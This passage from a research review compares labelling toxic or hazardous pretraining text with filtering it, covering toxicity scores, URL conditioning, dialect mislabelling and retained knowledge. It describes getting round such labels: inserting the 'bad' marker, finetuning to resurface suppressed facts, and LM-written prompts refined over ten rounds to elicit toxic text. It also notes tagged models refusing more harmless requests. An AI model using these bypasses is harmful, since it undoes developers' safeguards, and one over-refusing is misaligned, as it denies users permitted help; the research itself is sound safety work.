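The team ran the benchmarks without labels, although a developer would use the model with a label. They tested the label's effect on one writing task, turning structured data into sentences, and found no loss. Labelling more of the non-toxic text made the label more effective. In a model with 357 million parameters, toxic output with the label fell from 25% to 14% as the share of non-toxic samples with a label rose from 11% to 90%. Labelling text with Perspective's exact scores worked much worse than using just two values, perhaps because the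 model saw too few examples of each score.

### Labelling by source

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled documents by source website rather than by harmfulness. They put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. They trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

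Their results are the clearest measure of how much labels can hurt a model later used without them. The table shows a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten benchmarks, with no address in the prompt.

| Training text (160 billion tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none | 56.7 |

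Labelling everything lowered the average by 5.4 points, more than most losses other researchers have attributed to filtering. Leaving a tenth of the text unlabelled turned this loss into a small gain. The best version did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained each model once, so a one-point gain could easily be partly chance, but they found gains at all four model sizes and with three corpora.

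Random codes worked as well as the addresses, provided documents from the same site shared a code, so the improvement doesn't depend on what the addresses mean. The team suggest that labels help a model by grouping related documents. If so, labelling text as harmful or harmless might also help a little, but two groups carry far less information than thousands of websites. Labelling documents only by the ending of their address, such as "org", gave a smaller gain.

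Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic, as measured by Detoxify. It also reduced the toxicity of an ordinary model, though by less. Part of the effect may come from both models writing something like an encyclopedia entry, which is of limited use to a developer who wants polite answers to everyday questions.

The choice of web address also affected what the models seemed to know. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the labelled model scored 60.9% when the questions followed a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% when they followed 4chan's. A "good" label could have a similar side effect if the text marked "good" differs from the rest in ways other than toxicity. If the classifier is too strict, for example, the label might make a model write like a cautious press release or avoid subjects such as crime and war.

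The cooldown could undermine labels meant to make a model safer. If this last tenth of training includes unlabelled harmful text, the model may start to imitate it in response to ordinary prompts. Filtering only the cooldown data would avoid the problem, and the model would still have learned from the harmful text earlier. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they left open how labels interact with post-training.

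### Does a labelled model still recognise abuse?

There are good reasons to expect that it would. A labelled model sees the abuse and the replies to it, and when Wang, Finlayson and colleagues kept toxic Reddit sentences as context without training a model to write them, it became better at recognising toxicity. In principle, a model trained with markers even contains a toxicity classifier. By Bayes' rule, for any text $x$,

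$$\frac{p(\text{bad}\mid x)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{bad})}{p(x\mid \text{good})}\times\frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})}.$$

A developer could compare the probabilities the model assigns to a comment after each of the two markers. At best, this would reproduce the original classifier's labels, including its mistakes. Korbak and colleagues didn't test how well their models recognise toxicity.

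Prabhumoye and colleagues compared labelling with filtering, but their results are too noisy to show whether labelling avoids the cost of removal. They gave each model 32 worked examples and asked it to detect insults, lewd language and other offensive content in the Social Bias Frames dataset. As in Longpre and colleagues' tests, guessing scores 50. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 53.8, the filtered model 53.2 and the sentence-labelled model 54.9. At 8.3 billion, they scored 54.7, 61.0 and 61.7 respectively.

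At the larger size, both the filtered and the labelled model did much better than the ordinary one. If that were a real effect, removing toxic text would have improved recognition, contrary to what Longpre and colleagues found. More likely, the test is unreliable without finetuning, since one of the smaller labelled models scored 47.6, which is worse than guessing. When the team removed documents without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%. But if the starting score was near 50, as in their similar models, the filtered model was also guessing.

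Longpre and colleagues' finetuned models scored far above guessing, so their scores had much more room to fall. The obvious next experiment is to train models on labelled, filtered and unaltered versions of the same corpus, finetune them all as Longpre and colleagues did, and include the later rounds of DynaHate in the tests, since the filtered models lost the most there.

Sam and colleagues' probes provide only indirect evidence. They worked best on models trained from the start with Maini and colleagues' tags, but the tags and the probes' labels are based on the same safety scale. The result therefore partly shows that the models had learned that scale, not that they would recognise abuse it misses. The models were also trained on rewritten text and refusals, so we can't isolate the effect of the tags on benchmark scores.

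Tagging had a different drawback in that study. When the developer used the tags to steer generation, the models trained with them from early on refused slightly more harmless requests, although the answers they did give were more often helpful.

Even if filtering harmful text damages a model, it doesn't follow that labelling the text prevents the damage, though supporters of keeping it in the corpus sometimes treat the question as settled. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), for example, cites a 2020 paper for the claim that simple filtering can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs. That may well be true of strict filters.

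### Dialect text with the wrong label

Prabhumoye and colleagues give filtering's harm to minority dialects as a reason to prefer labels. They didn't test their models on any dialect, and neither did Korbak and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. With labelling, a biased classifier still marks harmless dialect text as harmful, but the text stays in the training data instead of being deleted.

In the invented corpus from the discussion of dialect filtering, labelling would keep all 10,000 documents in African American English. But the dialect would make up only 0.78% of the text marked "good", the same share as in the filtered corpus, and 5.5% of the harmless text marked "bad". The model would learn that "bad" text is about seven times as likely as "good" text to be in African American English.

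A model trained on labelled text should therefore understand African American English better than one trained on filtered text, because it was trained on more of it, but may be just as unlikely to write it after a "good" marker. It might even associate the dialect with bad text. Maini and colleagues' system, which discards continuations whenever the model predicts a warning tag, could then discard harmless answers in the dialect.

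Researchers could check this with the tweets that Welbl and colleagues used, by comparing a filtered model's loss on each dialect with a labelled model's loss after a "good" marker, after a "bad" marker and with no marker. If the labelled model did better than the filtered model on a dialect with no marker, but equally badly after "good", labelling would have preserved its understanding of that dialect without making it more useful to people who speak it.

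Mislabelling text is easier to fix than deleting it. A developer who finds after training that the labels biased the model against a dialect could finetune it on harmless text in that dialect marked "good". The model would already have learned the dialect's grammar and vocabulary from the mislabelled text.

### The harmful knowledge stays in the model

The main objection to labelling is that the model still learns what the labelled text contains. It is trained to predict every word of a "bad" passage, including any facts. Starting the prompt with a "good" marker makes the model less likely to use that knowledge, but anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can ask for it directly. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make a model write toxic text on request.

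This drawback is fairly small for abusive language. Insults are easy to find or invent, so a model that can write them gives a malicious user little new ability. Moderators also need a model that understands insults. The developer mainly wants to prevent abuse in ordinary use, and labels do this well.

Labelling hazardous biology text isn't enough if the developer plans to release the model's weights, because the model still learns the facts. Users could add the "bad" marker themselves, and deleting the marker from the model's vocabulary wouldn't delete the facts. A little finetuning would probably bring them out, since O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo another method of suppressing knowledge. Labels only help here if they determine where the model stores the knowledge, so that the developer can delete it, as with Roland and colleagues'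 removable modules.

A company that keeps its weights private can strip the marker from users' requests, but some prompts might still elicit harmful text despite the labelling. Korbak and colleagues tested this by having another language model write prompts to elicit unwanted text and refine the most successful ones over ten rounds. On average, models trained with labels resisted these attacks much better than ordinary models for toxicity and personal information, but the attacks were still improving when the test ended.

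The best attack on the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model. Labelling did not give the same protection for personal information, where the best attack extracted 0.036 items per character from the ordinary model and 0.058 from the labelled one. That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model may simply have continued with more made-up addresses. The score counts anything that looks like personal information, so it can't show whether the model revealed a real person's details.

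Personal information is hard to handle by labelling because it includes both kinds of target. Most names and places in a corpus are harmless and useful, so removing every document that contains many of them loses a lot of useful text, but a private phone number is a precise fact that the model shouldn't know at all. A developer could test labelling directly by planting invented phone numbers in "bad" sentences, then asking the model for them after each marker and again after finetuning. If the model produced the numbers, the developer would have to delete the private details but could keep the rest of each document.
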